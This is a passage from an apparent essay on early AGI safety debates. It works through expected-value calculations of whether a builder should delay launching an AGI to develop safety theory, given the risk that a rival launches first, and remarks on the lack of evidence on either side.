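| Chance of success after ten years of theory | Rival risk 10% | Rival risk 50% | Rival risk 80% |
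|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| 35% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 15% |

For example, suppose theory raises the builder's chance of a good outcome to 60%, and there is a 50% risk that a rival launches first, with a 10% chance of a good outcome. Waiting then gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, which is better than the 30% from launching now. If theory raises the builder's chance only to 35%, waiting gives 22.5%, which is worse. Waiting is better if the rival risk is below 60% in the first case or below 20% in the second. The same calculation applies to the risk of a catastrophe from another technology, except that the chance of a good outcome after the catastrophe would be closer to zero.

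If theory can mature only alongside working systems, as Goertzel's third claim holds, ten years of thinking without them will gain very little, and even a small risk that a rival launches first will favour going ahead. Yudkowsky would have rejected the starting figure of 30%. If the builder launching now and a rival each have a 1% chance of success, and theory would raise the builder's chance to just 5%, waiting is better even with a rival risk of 80%, because the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 1.8%.

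Neither side had evidence of how close any project was to AGI, or of whether a theory would make one safer. Legg's forecast that the theory would take longer than the machine was a guess, since nobody had produced either. Yudkowsky's "automatic killers" gave a reason to expect failure without the theory, but not an estimate of how much the theory would help.

Nobody had built an AGI by 2014, so a builder who began a ten-year wait in 2004 would not have lost the race. But the theory would not have been ready by then, either. In 2013 the Institute was still trying to work out how a machine could trust a successor that used the same proof system.
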